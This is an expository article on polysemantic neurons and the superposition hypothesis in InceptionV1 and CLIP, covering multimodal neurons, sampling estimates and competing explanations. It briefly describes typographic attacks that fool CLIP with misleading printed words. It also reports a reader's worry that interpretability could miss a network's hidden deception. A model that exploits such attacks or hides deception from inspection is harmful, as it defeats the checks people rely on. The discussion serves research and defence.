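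Schubert and colleagues had split the weights into a few components, which leaves fewer things to look at. But Voss and colleagues pointed out that the components can be polysemantic too. For example, when applied to a boundary detector, the basic version of the method puts detectors for changes in both directions into one component.

None of the eight later articles is about superposition, and the three on equivariance, changes in detail and visualizing weights don't mention it at all. In the first of these, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) noted that a neuron in a family of rotated copies may have "a small exception", and that treating it as a copy could therefore leave gaps in the researchers' understanding. The last two articles cover larger structures. *Branch Specialization* describes how neurons with related functions gather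 in the same branch of a layer, and the article on weight banding describes horizontal stripes in the weights of the last layers.

### From phenomenon to hypothesis

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues called superposition a "phenomenon" and listed it as one of their circuit motifs, but they called universality, their third claim, a "hypothesis". This wording suggests that they regarded superposition as something they had seen. In the article on equivariance, they used "phenomenon" in the same way for equivariance, weight banding and branch specialization, all patterns that can be found by looking at the neurons or weights.

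Olah was more tentative in his CVPR slides a few months after the essay. He wrote only that some neurons respond to surprising mixtures. He listed as open questions how widespread polysemanticity is, why it forms, and whether anyone could detect it without a person inspecting the neuron. He also asked whether there are "hidden features" that researchers never see because they are always small parts of many neurons. This is the idea of superposition, though the slides never use the word. The essay had already offered an explanation for why polysemantic neurons form, so the slides suggest that Olah didn't consider the matter settled.

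In the CLIP article of March 2021, Goh and colleagues referred to "the superposition hypothesis". The thread had published no test of superposition in the meantime, so new evidence there can't explain the change. The new wording suits the claim about packing better, because that claim was still untested.

### What readers took from it

Early readers of *Zoom In* mostly discussed its three claims. *Distill*, an item about the essay in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, listed "car + dog superposition neurons" among the examples that support the claim about circuits, along with curve detectors and dog heads. It described the evidence for that claim as substantive and didn't distinguish the essay's observations from its proposals.

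An enthusiastic summary for AI safety researchers, written just after the essay came out, highlighted the dog heads and the detectors for changes in detail but left out polysemantic neurons. One reader worried that researchers might become very good at explaining 95% of a network's weights while missing something important, such as deception, in the other 5%. The summary's writer replied that something so important would probably stay hidden only if the network were actively obscuring it. Another participant doubted this, and thought that even a fairly simple computation might be hard to unravel by default. Polysemantic neurons would have been a good example of this, since nothing in InceptionV1's training rewards hiding its car detector, but nobody in the exchange mentioned them.

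Other researchers were independently finding mixed neurons. In 2020, Mu and Andreas published work on compositional explanations, which describe a neuron with a combination of concepts instead of a single one. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists them alongside the Circuits thread among those who noticed neurons in vision models that seem to fire for unrelated concepts. A description such as "cat or car" fits 4e:55 well without assuming why the network mixed the two.

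## What did the neurons of CLIP respond to, and were they polysemantic?

InceptionV1 learned from photographs labeled with 1,000 fixed categories. CLIP, which the same researchers studied next, learned from pictures and the text that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP's neurons respond to a much wider mix of things than InceptionV1's do, which makes it harder to tell whether those things are unrelated.

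### How CLIP learned

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images with their texts. At each step they took 32,768 pairs, and the networks had to work out which text belonged to which image. With $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of text $j$, the similarity of the two is the cosine of the angle between them:

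$$s_{ij} = \frac{\langle u_i, v_j\rangle}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

The error for image $i$ is then

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a number, also learned, that sets how much small differences in similarity count. Training reduces this error by moving each image's embedding towards its own text and away from the other 32,767. A matching term does the same for each text.

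CLIP has no built-in list of categories. To sort photographs, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each category, and CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

A network that matches pictures with captions benefits from recognizing whatever captions mention, including politicians, brands, moods and places, and from reading text in the pictures. Alec Radford noticed early on that CLIP was learning to read, and he and his colleagues measured how well. They turned sentences from film reviews into pictures of text and trained a simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. It was right 80.5% of the time, about as often as a simple method that works on the text itself. CLIP was much worse at reading house numbers in street photographs, with an accuracy of 51%.

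Goh and colleagues mainly studied a version of CLIP called RN50x4. Its image side is a convolutional network that uses about four times as much computation as ResNet-50. Almost all of their article is about the 2,560 neurons in the network's last convolutional layer. An attention layer then combines this layer's outputs across the image, weighting some positions more than others, to produce an embedding of 640 numbers. Goh and colleagues found the same kinds of neuron in all the CLIP models they examined, but they had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest one and couldn't explain why.

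### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

Neuron 244 of CLIP fires for photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, photographs of spiders, comics, spider-shaped icons and pictures of the word "spider". Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov came across it while looking through dataset examples, and it became the best-known neuron in CLIP. For comparison, Goh and colleagues showed neuron 483 of InceptionV1, a general person detector, which fires for photographs of faces but hardly at all for drawings of faces or for text. They called neurons like 244 "multimodal" because they respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Neuron 244 is on the image side of CLIP, so it responds to the word only when the word appears in a picture.

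The name and the framing come from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from electrodes implanted in the brains of eight people with epilepsy. One unit (a neuron, or a few that the electrode can't tell apart) responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. It did not respond to pictures of anyone else as Catwoman.

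The 2005 letter explicitly avoids claiming that the brain has a neuron for Halle Berry and nothing else, though people often read the result that way. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. Eight of those 51 responded to two people, or to a person and an object. Quian Quiroga and colleagues pointed out that a session lasted only about half an hour, so they could show each patient only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. If a unit responded to just one person, a search with about 90 pictures would almost never find that person. The success of such short searches suggested to them that each unit responds to more than one class of image. The same reasoning applies to artificial neurons, except that a researcher can show a network millions of images.

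*Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), includes Sheridan Feucht's view that the comparison is a little odd, since CLIP has to map images to the high-level concepts in captions to succeed at its task, and the Halle Berry neurons are themselves contentious. According to the notes, Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 letter, now doubts that line of work. Rey, Gori and colleagues, including Quian Quiroga, still argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that neurons in this part of the brain mostly do not represent sensory details. Neuron 244 in CLIP responds as it does whichever side is right about the brain.

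Goh and colleagues also declined to call their neurons "grandmother neurons", the traditional name for hypothetical neurons that respond only to one person or idea, because neurons in CLIP also respond, more weakly, to related things. A neuron for Barack Obama also fires for Michelle Obama, and one for the morning fires for pictures of breakfast. The researchers compared such neurons to topic features, which language models learn because words on the same topic occur together. They reasoned that when CLIP aligns its text and image networks, either the text network must lose its topic features or the image network must develop visual counterparts.

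### One theme or several unrelated things

Neuron 244 responds to a spider, a man in a red suit and the letters of a word, which share no visual feature and look at least as different as cats and cars. But one idea, Spider-Man, connects them, so in the vocabulary of 2020 the neuron is multifaceted and not polysemantic. In its summary of the study, OpenAI called such neurons "extreme examples" of multifaceted neurons that work at a higher level of abstraction. InceptionV1's dog head detector combines two views of the same object, whereas neuron 244 combines things related only through a comic book.

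Judging whether such a neuron is polysemantic therefore requires knowing what people associate with each other. Someone who had never heard of Spider-Man could reasonably call the Spider-Man neuron polysemantic, because it would seem to respond to both spiders and masked acrobats. When Goh and colleagues visualized a neuron for South Africa, the optimized image contained the text "Imbewu", which meant nothing to them until they learned that it is the name of a South African television drama. They suspected that CLIP's three neurons for different parts of Africa differ in further ways, but said they lacked the cultural knowledge to see how.

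It's also possible to see too much unity in a neuron, because with enough effort a person can connect almost any two things. CLIP has a neuron for angels that also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. The connection is real, but it's between names. Goh and colleagues counted this among the neurons with a secondary link to a region. They also described "conjoined" neurons, whose facets overlap in similarly superficial ways.

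The most difficult cases involve prejudice. One neuron responds to images of words such as "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check whether this link was limited to one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared the whole layer's activations for pictures of different words, after subtracting the average for 10,000 English words. Among words that don't contain "terror", "Muslims" was the most similar to "Terrorist", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. So the layer as a whole links the two, presumably because captions on the internet do.

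*Zoom In* doesn't specify whether a polysemantic neuron's facets have to be unrelated in the world or in the training data, so its definition doesn't settle whether that neuron is polysemantic. For superposition, the training data matters. If training on captions rewards a network for treating two things alike, the network may have learned one prejudiced feature, and a neuron that responds to both things doesn't necessarily mean the network is short of neurons.

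### Fifty neurons

Goh and colleagues estimated how common polysemantic neurons are by sorting a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer into groups. They judged 76% of them interpretable and 18% polysemantic with facets that make sense individually, and couldn't interpret the remaining 6%. In numbers of neurons, that is 38, 9 and 3. They gave a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable neurons, which matches the usual formula:

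$$0.76 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times 0.24}{50}} \approx 0.76 \pm 0.12$$

The article gives no interval for the polysemantic neurons, but the same formula gives a range of about 7% to 29%. If the sample came from RN50x4, that would be about 190 to 730 of the layer's 2,560 neurons. For the three uninterpretable neurons, the formula gives a lower limit below zero because the sample is too small for it to work.

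So the people who judged these neurons would probably have found more than half of the layer interpretable, and a considerable minority polysemantic, if they had judged the whole layer. The sample can't show whether CLIP is more or less polysemantic than InceptionV1, because the group gave no count for InceptionV1, or whether polysemantic neurons become more common with depth, because it covers only the end of the network.

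The interval accounts for chance in which neurons were sampled, but not for mistakes in judging them. The article doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 50 neurons, how many people judged each one or how often they agreed. Another estimate in the article shows how much a definition can matter. To estimate how many neurons respond to geographic regions, Goh and colleagues looked at the five English words that most excite each neuron when shown as images. All five were geographic for 64 neurons, or 2.5%. When they also counted neurons that respond to less explicit words, such as "hockey" for Canada, they arrived at about 4% on a conservative definition and perhaps 8% on a liberal one. They were unsure, for example, whether to include polysemantic neurons with one regional facet.

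The 18% figure for polysemantic neurons is more likely too low than too high. The researchers first surveyed thousands of neurons using optimised images and the photographs and words that excite each neuron most. These methods show only strong responses, so a neuron that also responds weakly to something unrelated would probably pass as interpretable. The researchers could also have missed a cultural connection between the things a neuron responds to and wrongly counted it as polysemantic, but this probably happened less often.

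Later researchers tried to assess polysemanticity without relying on human judgement. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied versions of CLIP whose image side is a transformer, a type of network built around attention. They found the direction in which each neuron pushes CLIP's embedding of an image and expressed it as a weighted sum of text embeddings. They concluded that each neuron corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars.

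That sounds far worse than 18%, but the method makes such a result hard to avoid. In Gandelsman and colleagues' main examples, the sum for each neuron contains 128 pieces of text, so even a neuron with a single meaning would get 128 descriptions. Better evidence comes from their use of the overlaps to fool CLIP. They generated images containing concepts that share neurons with the wrong category, and CLIP misclassified a significant number of them, so some of the overlaps must be real. However, these overlaps come from a different kind of network and concern how a neuron affects the output, not what activates it.

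*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a score for polysemanticity. It takes the images that excite a neuron most, converts them to embeddings, divides them into two clusters and measures how much the clusters differ in direction. A user study checked the score against people's judgements. The score treats every neuron in the same way, whereas a person may become less consistent after judging many neurons. But it depends on the network that supplies the embeddings. If that network learned from captions, as CLIP did, it would probably place spiders fairly close to Spider-Man, and it might place Islam close to terrorism.

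### What the weaker activations meant

Goh and colleagues looked at the full range of activations for a few neurons. They most closely studied the neuron for Donald Trump, the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They divided its range into equal steps, from strongest inhibition to strongest excitation, and collected the same number of images for each step. Very strong activations are so rare that they had to run millions of images through the network to fill the top steps. They then sorted about 650 images into categories by hand to estimate how likely each category is at a given level of activation.

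Goh and colleagues measured the Trump neuron's activations in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump, including caricatures, effigies and "Make America Great Again" hats. In a separate test, they collected photographs of well-known people giving speeches and compared the typical activation for each person. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with Trump, also excited the neuron, but less than Trump did. They described the neuron's responses as a landscape of associations in which Trump is "the tallest peak".

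The strongest negative values came from musicians such as Eminem, the video game Fortnite, and images connected with black and gay rights. Because the rights category contained only four images, the researchers also tested the top ten image search results for each of the two topics, chosen without looking at the activations, and found values of about −3 to −6 standard deviations. The ReLU then sets all these negative values to zero, so later layers can't use this neuron to distinguish a rainbow flag from a blank wall. When a picture also contains something that excites the neuron, the negative weights still cancel part of the excitation.

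These plots are much better evidence about one neuron than a set of top images. But they show what share of the images at each activation level belongs to a category. Goh and colleagues noted that a rare category that barely excites the neuron would therefore be lost among the enormous number of images with activations near zero.

They also labelled more than 400 images for a neuron they described as responding to East Africa. This label is uncertain, since the caption of their plot identifies the neuron as the one that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", a country in West Africa. At strong activations the images showed flags, country names, maps, and the logos of mobile phone companies and television networks. At medium activations they mostly showed people of African descent. No other neuron the group had studied closely had changed its apparent meaning like this between medium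 and strong activations. Medium activations are far more common than strong ones, so a researcher who saw only the top images would base their description on a small share of the cases in which the neuron fires.

This may look like a polysemantic neuron that responds to flags and to faces. Goh and colleagues suggested another explanation, which is that a person's ethnicity is weak evidence about the region but present in every picture of people, while a flag is strong evidence but rare. Bayes' rule shows how one property can produce both levels. With $R$ for "this image is about the region" and $e$ for something visible in it,

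$$\log\frac{P(R\mid e)}{P(\text{not }R\mid e)} = \log\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)} + \log\frac{P(e\mid R)}{P(e\mid \text{not }R)}$$

If a certain flag is 1,000 times as common in images about the region as in other images, and faces of a certain kind are 10 times as common, the flag adds 6.9 (the natural log of 1,000) to the total evidence for the region and the face adds 2.3. A neuron that tracks this total responds to a single property, yet the images that activate it moderately will be mostly faces and those that activate it strongly will be mostly flags. This is a guess about how the real neuron works. If it is right, the neuron is monosemantic, but it also uses people's looks as evidence of where they are from.

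### Drawing one facet at a time

Feature visualization works badly on neurons with facets as different as those of neuron 244, because it either mixes several facets in one image or shows only one. To address this, researchers could already start the visualization from photographs of one facet or penalise images for resembling each other. Goh developed a third method, faceted feature visualization, which lets the researcher choose the theme of the image, such as faces, text, logos, architecture or nature.

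The researcher first collects images of the theme and trains a simple classifier on one of the lower layers to distinguish them from ordinary images. The classifier has one weight for each activation in that layer, and together the weights form a list $w$. Next, the calculation that leads from the image $x$ to the neuron is split into two parts. The function $g$ turns the image into the activations of the lower layer, and $f$ turns those into the activation of the neuron. The method then looks for the image that maximises

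$$f(g(x)) + w^T\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The term $f(g(x))$ is the neuron's activation, as in ordinary feature visualization. In the other term, $\nabla f(g(x))$ lists how much a small change in each lower activation would change the neuron's activation. The $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so $g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))$ estimates how much each lower activation contributes to the neuron. Multiplying these estimates by $w$ and adding them up gives a large number if the neuron is firing because of things that belong to the theme.

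Goh and colleagues considered the simpler objective $f(g(x)) + w^Tg(x)$, but it produced much worse images. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the lower layer has three activations, $g_1$ for spider legs, $g_2$ for the letters of "spider" and $g_3$ for other lettering, and the neuron computes $f = 3g_1 + 2g_2$. The theme is text, so $w = (0, 1, 1)$. The simpler objective is

$$3g_1 + 2g_2 + (g_2 + g_3) = 3g_1 + 3g_2 + g_3$$

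and rewards the image for containing any writing at all. The gradient of $f$ is $(3, 2, 0)$, so the faceted objective is

$$3g_1 + 2g_2 + 2g_2 = 3g_1 + 4g_2$$

The researchers write that the gradient "acts as a filter". Lettering that the neuron does not respond to no longer contributes anything, and the word "spider" now contributes more than the legs.

The method produced memorable pictures, such as a smiling face for the happiness neuron. It's less useful for deciding whether a neuron is polysemantic, because the researcher has to choose the theme in advance. If a happiness neuron also responded to tractors, the method would reveal this only if someone tried a theme that includes tractors. The objective also pushes every image towards the chosen theme, so a face in the result doesn't prove that faces matter to the neuron. To test that, one would have to check how strongly the image excites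 the neuron.

### Misleading labels

Text in an image also affects how CLIP classifies it. After Radford found that CLIP was using text to identify images, he suggested attacking it with writing. Goh and colleagues put misleading handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed the classification, and called these typographic attacks. They then printed a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7% to 8% of the pixels. With "trash", a classifier built on CLIP labelled 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. With "shark" it labelled 62.2% as great white sharks, and with "$$$" it labelled 36.4% as piggy banks. They had found "trash" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that respond both to an object and to words, so they had correctly predicted mistakes of the whole network from the responses of single neurons. But they didn't test whether the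 attacks would still work with those neurons removed, and CLIP may also process text in other ways. In versions of CLIP with a transformer, *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the effect to particular attention heads, the units that move information between parts of the image. Switching them off improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on images with misleading text and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. The weakness is still widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

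### Concepts without a neuron of their own

RN50x4's last convolutional layer has 2,560 neurons, and CLIP can recognize many more things than that. Radford and colleagues built its training set by searching the internet with 500,000 queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. CLIP doesn't necessarily distinguish everything in these queries, but the layer can't have a separate neuron for more than a small fraction of them.

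Goh and colleagues noted that most of the people CLIP recognizes have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons, often ones for related things. For example, the Trump neuron helps to represent Mike Pence. Chance seems to partly determine which concepts get their own neuron. Every CLIP model they examined had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and apparently included it in a neuron for Europe.

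They studied such combinations most thoroughly for emotions. CLIP has dozens of neurons for emotions, and English has many more words for them. Ignoring positions in the image, the score that CLIP gives to an image and a text is roughly

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^T\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the 2,560 neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ represents the text and $W$ is a fixed table of weights. For a given text, $W x_{\text{text}}$ is a list with one weight per neuron, or in other words a direction. The researchers calculated such directions for sentences like "I feel bored", using emotion words from a chart that psychologists use. They then looked for a small set of neurons that best distinguishes the words. "Bored" came out as relaxed plus grumpy, "jealous" as success plus grumpy,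 and "intimate" as a soft smile plus a heart minus sickness. To check these results, they took the most important neuron for each word, raised its activation artificially while CLIP looked at a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the word went up.

These equations simplify what CLIP computes. The search was designed to return only a few neurons, and the researchers also removed by hand those that respond to bigrams (pairs of letters or words). The formula gives each neuron one fixed effect on the output, an approximation that Goh and colleagues called "somewhat extreme".

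Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, later used a larger CLIP model, RN50x16, to test the approximation that each neuron has a single effect. It was good but not exact. When they replaced the contribution of each neuron in the last layer with a single direction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. With four directions per neuron, it was 70.0%. Neurons need several directions because the attention layer has several heads, each of which attends to different parts of the image and passes the neuron's signal on in its own direction. For example, a butterfly neuron contributes through one head mainly when the butterflies are on clothing. Even the neuron-head pairs were still somewhat polysemantic.

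A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons, even if none of them is polysemantic. Thirty emotion neurons form 435 pairs, so in principle they could represent hundreds of emotions while each neuron keeps one meaning. If a bored face looks relaxed and somewhat grumpy, the neurons for those two emotions keep their usual meanings when they fire for it. The car circuit in InceptionV1 is different because the neurons that carry the car signal mainly detect dogs, and cars don't look like dogs.

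These combinations alone don't show that CLIP packs in more features than it has neurons. If "bored" is just the sum of "relaxed" and "grumpy", the two neurons represent two independent quantities, and "bored" is a name for images where both are high. A picture of one relaxed person and one grumpy person would produce the same total as a picture of a bored person once the attention layer had combined the positions. If the layer were packing in extra features, it could usually distinguish these cases, but nobody tested this for the emotions.

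CLIP's output does provide a mild example of packing. According to Radford and colleagues' table, RN50x16 has an embedding of 768 numbers. The 70.7% accuracy that Bu and Gandelsman started from came from sorting images into 1,000 categories, each with its own direction in this space. At most 768 of those directions can be mutually orthogonal, so some must overlap. The overlap does little harm because CLIP only has to find the best match for each image, not report the strengths of several categories at once. This is close to the condition in *Zoom In* that cars and dogs must not occur together. But this packing is in the embedding, and it doesn't explain why a neuron one step earlier responds to two unrelated things.

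Radford and colleagues had used CLIP's embeddings to place about a third of their test photographs within 25 kilometres of where they were taken, by comparing them with a million photographs of known location. OpenAI reported that CLIP often recognized the researchers' own photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but they couldn't find a San Francisco neuron. They also couldn't break the city down into meaningful parts, such as "California" plus "city", as they had broken "bored" down into relaxed and grumpy. They believed that the information was somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction or in some more complicated form. San Francisco may therefore be one of the hidden features that Olah had asked about in 2020.

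## What else could explain a polysemantic neuron?

A neuron can respond to unrelated things even in a layer with more neurons than it needs, so a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that its layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats it as a hypothesis for large language models. Researchers have proposed several other causes, including one that Goh and colleagues raised in the CLIP article.

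### Conjoined neurons

The unrelated concepts that excite a polysemantic neuron in CLIP often have similarly spelled names, and CLIP can read the text in pictures. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and "ass", and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues called such neurons "conjoined". Their concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here the spelling, and then generalise in different directions.

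A neuron that responded only to the letters "Phil" would detect one shared feature, so it wouldn't be polysemantic. A conjoined neuron also has facets with nothing in common, and Goh and colleagues placed it midway between a neuron that detects a shared low-level feature and one that detects independent cases.

They suggested three reasons why a network might have such neurons. The neuron could be left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet tell the two concepts apart in the facet where they overlap. The model may still find them hard to tell apart in some cases, for example when the text is in a large font. Or conjoining the concepts may make packing more efficient, as in the superposition hypothesis, which is the only one of the three explanations that requires a shortage of neurons.

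A different measurement could support each suggestion. If the neuron is a leftover, copies of the network saved early in training should contain a neuron for words that look like "Phil", and that neuron should later acquire its separate facets. If the words are still hard to distinguish, the whole layer should respond to them almost identically when they appear in large fonts. The researchers could have checked this with the method they used to compare the layer's responses to "Terrorist" and "Muslims". If packing is the cause, the neuron should lose its second concept in a wide enough network.

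Goh and colleagues also cautioned that the links might be coincidences, since each concept has many facets that could overlap. If two concepts have ten facets each, there are 100 pairs of facets. If each pair has a 1% chance of looking alike to someone searching for a link, the chance of finding at least one link is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show why three striking examples aren't enough to rule out coincidence. A fair test would be to have people look for links both between concepts that share a neuron and between randomly paired concepts from different neurons, then compare how often they find one.

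Evidence that spelling produces mixed neurons has since come from language models. A neuron that fires for "bank" in sentences about money and about rivers looks polysemantic, but it may respond only to the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared how similarly neurons respond to the same word with different meanings and to different words with the same meaning. Responses overlapped more for the same word than for the same meaning in all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning.

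This accounts for only part of the polysemanticity in those models. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for this effect in GPT-2, they reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons it had flagged, a share they consider a conservative lower bound. Their neurons also differ from the conjoined ones in CLIP, since a neuron that responds to the word "bank" in all its senses has a single facet. Still, these neurons show that a network can treat things the same way because they look similar, without any pressure to save space.

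Conjoining also matters for neuron 4e:55. The whiskers and chrome in its optimised images suggest that the finished neuron detects more than bright round spots. But it could have begun as a detector for those spots and learned to respond to the rest of the cat and the car during training. In that case, it would still pair cats with cars because of a resemblance. Images optimised on the finished network can't show how the neuron developed.

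### Two features on one neuron by accident

Training starts from random weights, so some neurons respond slightly to a useful feature by chance, and training amplifies the response. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argued that one neuron can by chance be the best starting point for two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and end up representing both. They call this incidental polysemanticity, and it can happen even if there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

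*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report by the same group, sets out the argument in detail. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, each pair of features has a $1/m$ chance of starting out on the same neuron. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is about $n^2/2m$, which is half the number of neurons if a layer has as many neurons as features.

To see what training does with these collisions, the group used a small network much like the one that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition, but with at least as many neurons as features and an added penalty that favours few active neurons. If $W_i$ is the list of weights that connects feature $i$ to the neurons, training minimises

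$$\sum_i \Big[\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W_i\rVert_1\Big]$$

The first term is small when the network represents feature $i$ at full strength, and the middle term measures interference between features. In the last term, $\lVert W_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

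The penalty makes the neurons compete for each feature. Ignoring interference, the size of the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$ changes at the rate

$$\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda$$

Larger weights grow faster, but the penalty shrinks all weights equally, so weights above the threshold $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ grow and the others shrink. The threshold rises as the network learns the feature. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it goes from 0.01 at $\lVert W_i\rVert^2 = 0.9$ to 0.1 at $\lVert W_i\rVert^2 = 0.99$. Eventually a single neuron represents the feature, most likely the one that had the largest weight at the start.

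If two features compete for the same neuron with weights of the same sign, they interfere, and one or both lose the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The final ReLU can separate the two, so training doesn't push them onto different neurons. Half of all collisions have opposite signs, which gives about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. The group trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results matched the formula fairly well. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the smallest network and 4 for the largest, which has sixteen neurons for every feature.

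So a fairly large share of polysemantic neurons doesn't imply that a layer has too few neurons for its features. Goh and colleagues judged 18% of the CLIP neurons they sampled to be polysemantic. In a layer of 2,560 neurons, the formula would give that share with only about 2,170 features. The formula may not hold for CLIP, but the calculation shows that 18% of neurons could be polysemantic even in a layer with more neurons than features.

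The result from the small network is harder to extend to InceptionV1. In the small network, features that share a neuron take opposite signs, and training breaks up pairs with the same sign. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 fires for both cats and cars, and its ReLU prevents negative activations, so these two features can't take opposite signs. *Incidental polysemanticity* mentions that features can also share a neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context and the network uses the context to tell them apart. This could apply to cats and cars, but the experiments with 256 features didn't test it.

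The small network also depends on a penalty that the group acknowledged isn't very common in practice, though the later paper reports that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. One reader objected that the network was only given one feature at a time, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall substantially, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together. The group replied that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test this.

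### Features that don't line up with neurons

Both accidental sharing and superposition assume that training has some reason to put features on neurons. If it doesn't, features can lie in other directions, and polysemantic neurons are what we should expect. A layer with two neurons and two features is enough to show this. Let $c$ be the strength of a cat feature and $r$ the strength of a car feature, and let the network store them after turning them by an angle $\theta$:

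$$n_1 = c\cos\theta - r\sin\theta, \qquad n_2 = c\sin\theta + r\cos\theta$$

If $\theta = 0$, each neuron responds to one feature. If $\theta = 45°$, a cat of strength 1 gives the activations (0.71, 0.71) and a car of strength 1 gives (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, and neuron 2 fires equally for cats and cars. But the two directions are still at right angles, since their dot product is $0.71 \times (-0.71) + 0.71 \times 0.71 = 0$. A later layer can recover the cat's strength exactly as $n_1\cos\theta + n_2\sin\theta$, even in a picture that also contains a car. At smaller angles the mixture is harder to notice. If $\theta = 10°$, neuron 2 responds to cars at 0.98 and to cats at 0.17, so a researcher would probably describe it as a car neuron with a weak second facet.

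Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a 45° rotation to explain why they define superposition by the directions of features instead of the responses of neurons. In the definition they adopt, a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other and a single method of reading the layer recovers all of them to a chosen accuracy. Rotation doesn't change the angles between directions, so it can make every neuron in a layer polysemantic without putting any feature in superposition. To decide whether a layer packs in extra features, they count the recoverable features per neuron. A count above 1 means that it does, and in the rotation example the count is exactly 1.

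The rotated layer would still count as superposition in the looser sense used in *Zoom In*. A footnote to the Alignment Forum post that separates superposition from polysemanticity notes that this sense is closer to the word's meaning in quantum mechanics, where a state is or isn't a superposition depending on which quantities one chooses to observe.

The ReLU creates pressure during training to line features up with neurons, but that pressure can be weak. In the rotated layer, the ReLU replaces the −0.71 that a car produces in neuron 1 with 0, so a car gives (0, 0.71). The next layer can still read the cat as $\sqrt{2}\,n_1$ and the car as $\sqrt{2}\,(n_2 - n_1)$, and both readings are right when only one of the two is present. If both are present at strength 1, the activations are 0 and 1.41, and the layer reads no cat and a car of strength 2. The rotation therefore causes errors only in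 pictures with both a cat and a car. The Alignment Forum post makes the general argument that when features rarely occur together, there is little pressure to line them up with neurons, and regularisation or the randomness of training may outweigh it. Superposition also causes few errors when features rarely occur together, so the fact that cats and cars seldom share a picture doesn't favour either explanation.

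A network can also have a use for mixtures. The post's example is a layer that multiplies two independent quantities $x$ and $y$, for which it can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

ReLU neurons can approximate the two squares with a series of straight lines, so these neurons respond to $x+y$ or to $x-y$. A researcher who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find that each neuron responds to both and might call it polysemantic, even though the layer represents only two quantities. The post's author thinks this explains some seemingly polysemantic neurons, but not the clear cases in which the features are almost certainly unrelated.

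Zhou, Bau and colleagues' random rotations of AlexNet rule out the most extreme version of this explanation, because they showed that single neurons are easier to understand than random mixtures of neurons. Goh and colleagues had the same impression of CLIP but did not measure it. Many features in these networks must therefore lie on or near neurons. A few could still lie elsewhere, possibly including a car feature spread over several neurons of mixed4d. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also allows for such exceptions in layers where a ReLU singles out the neurons.

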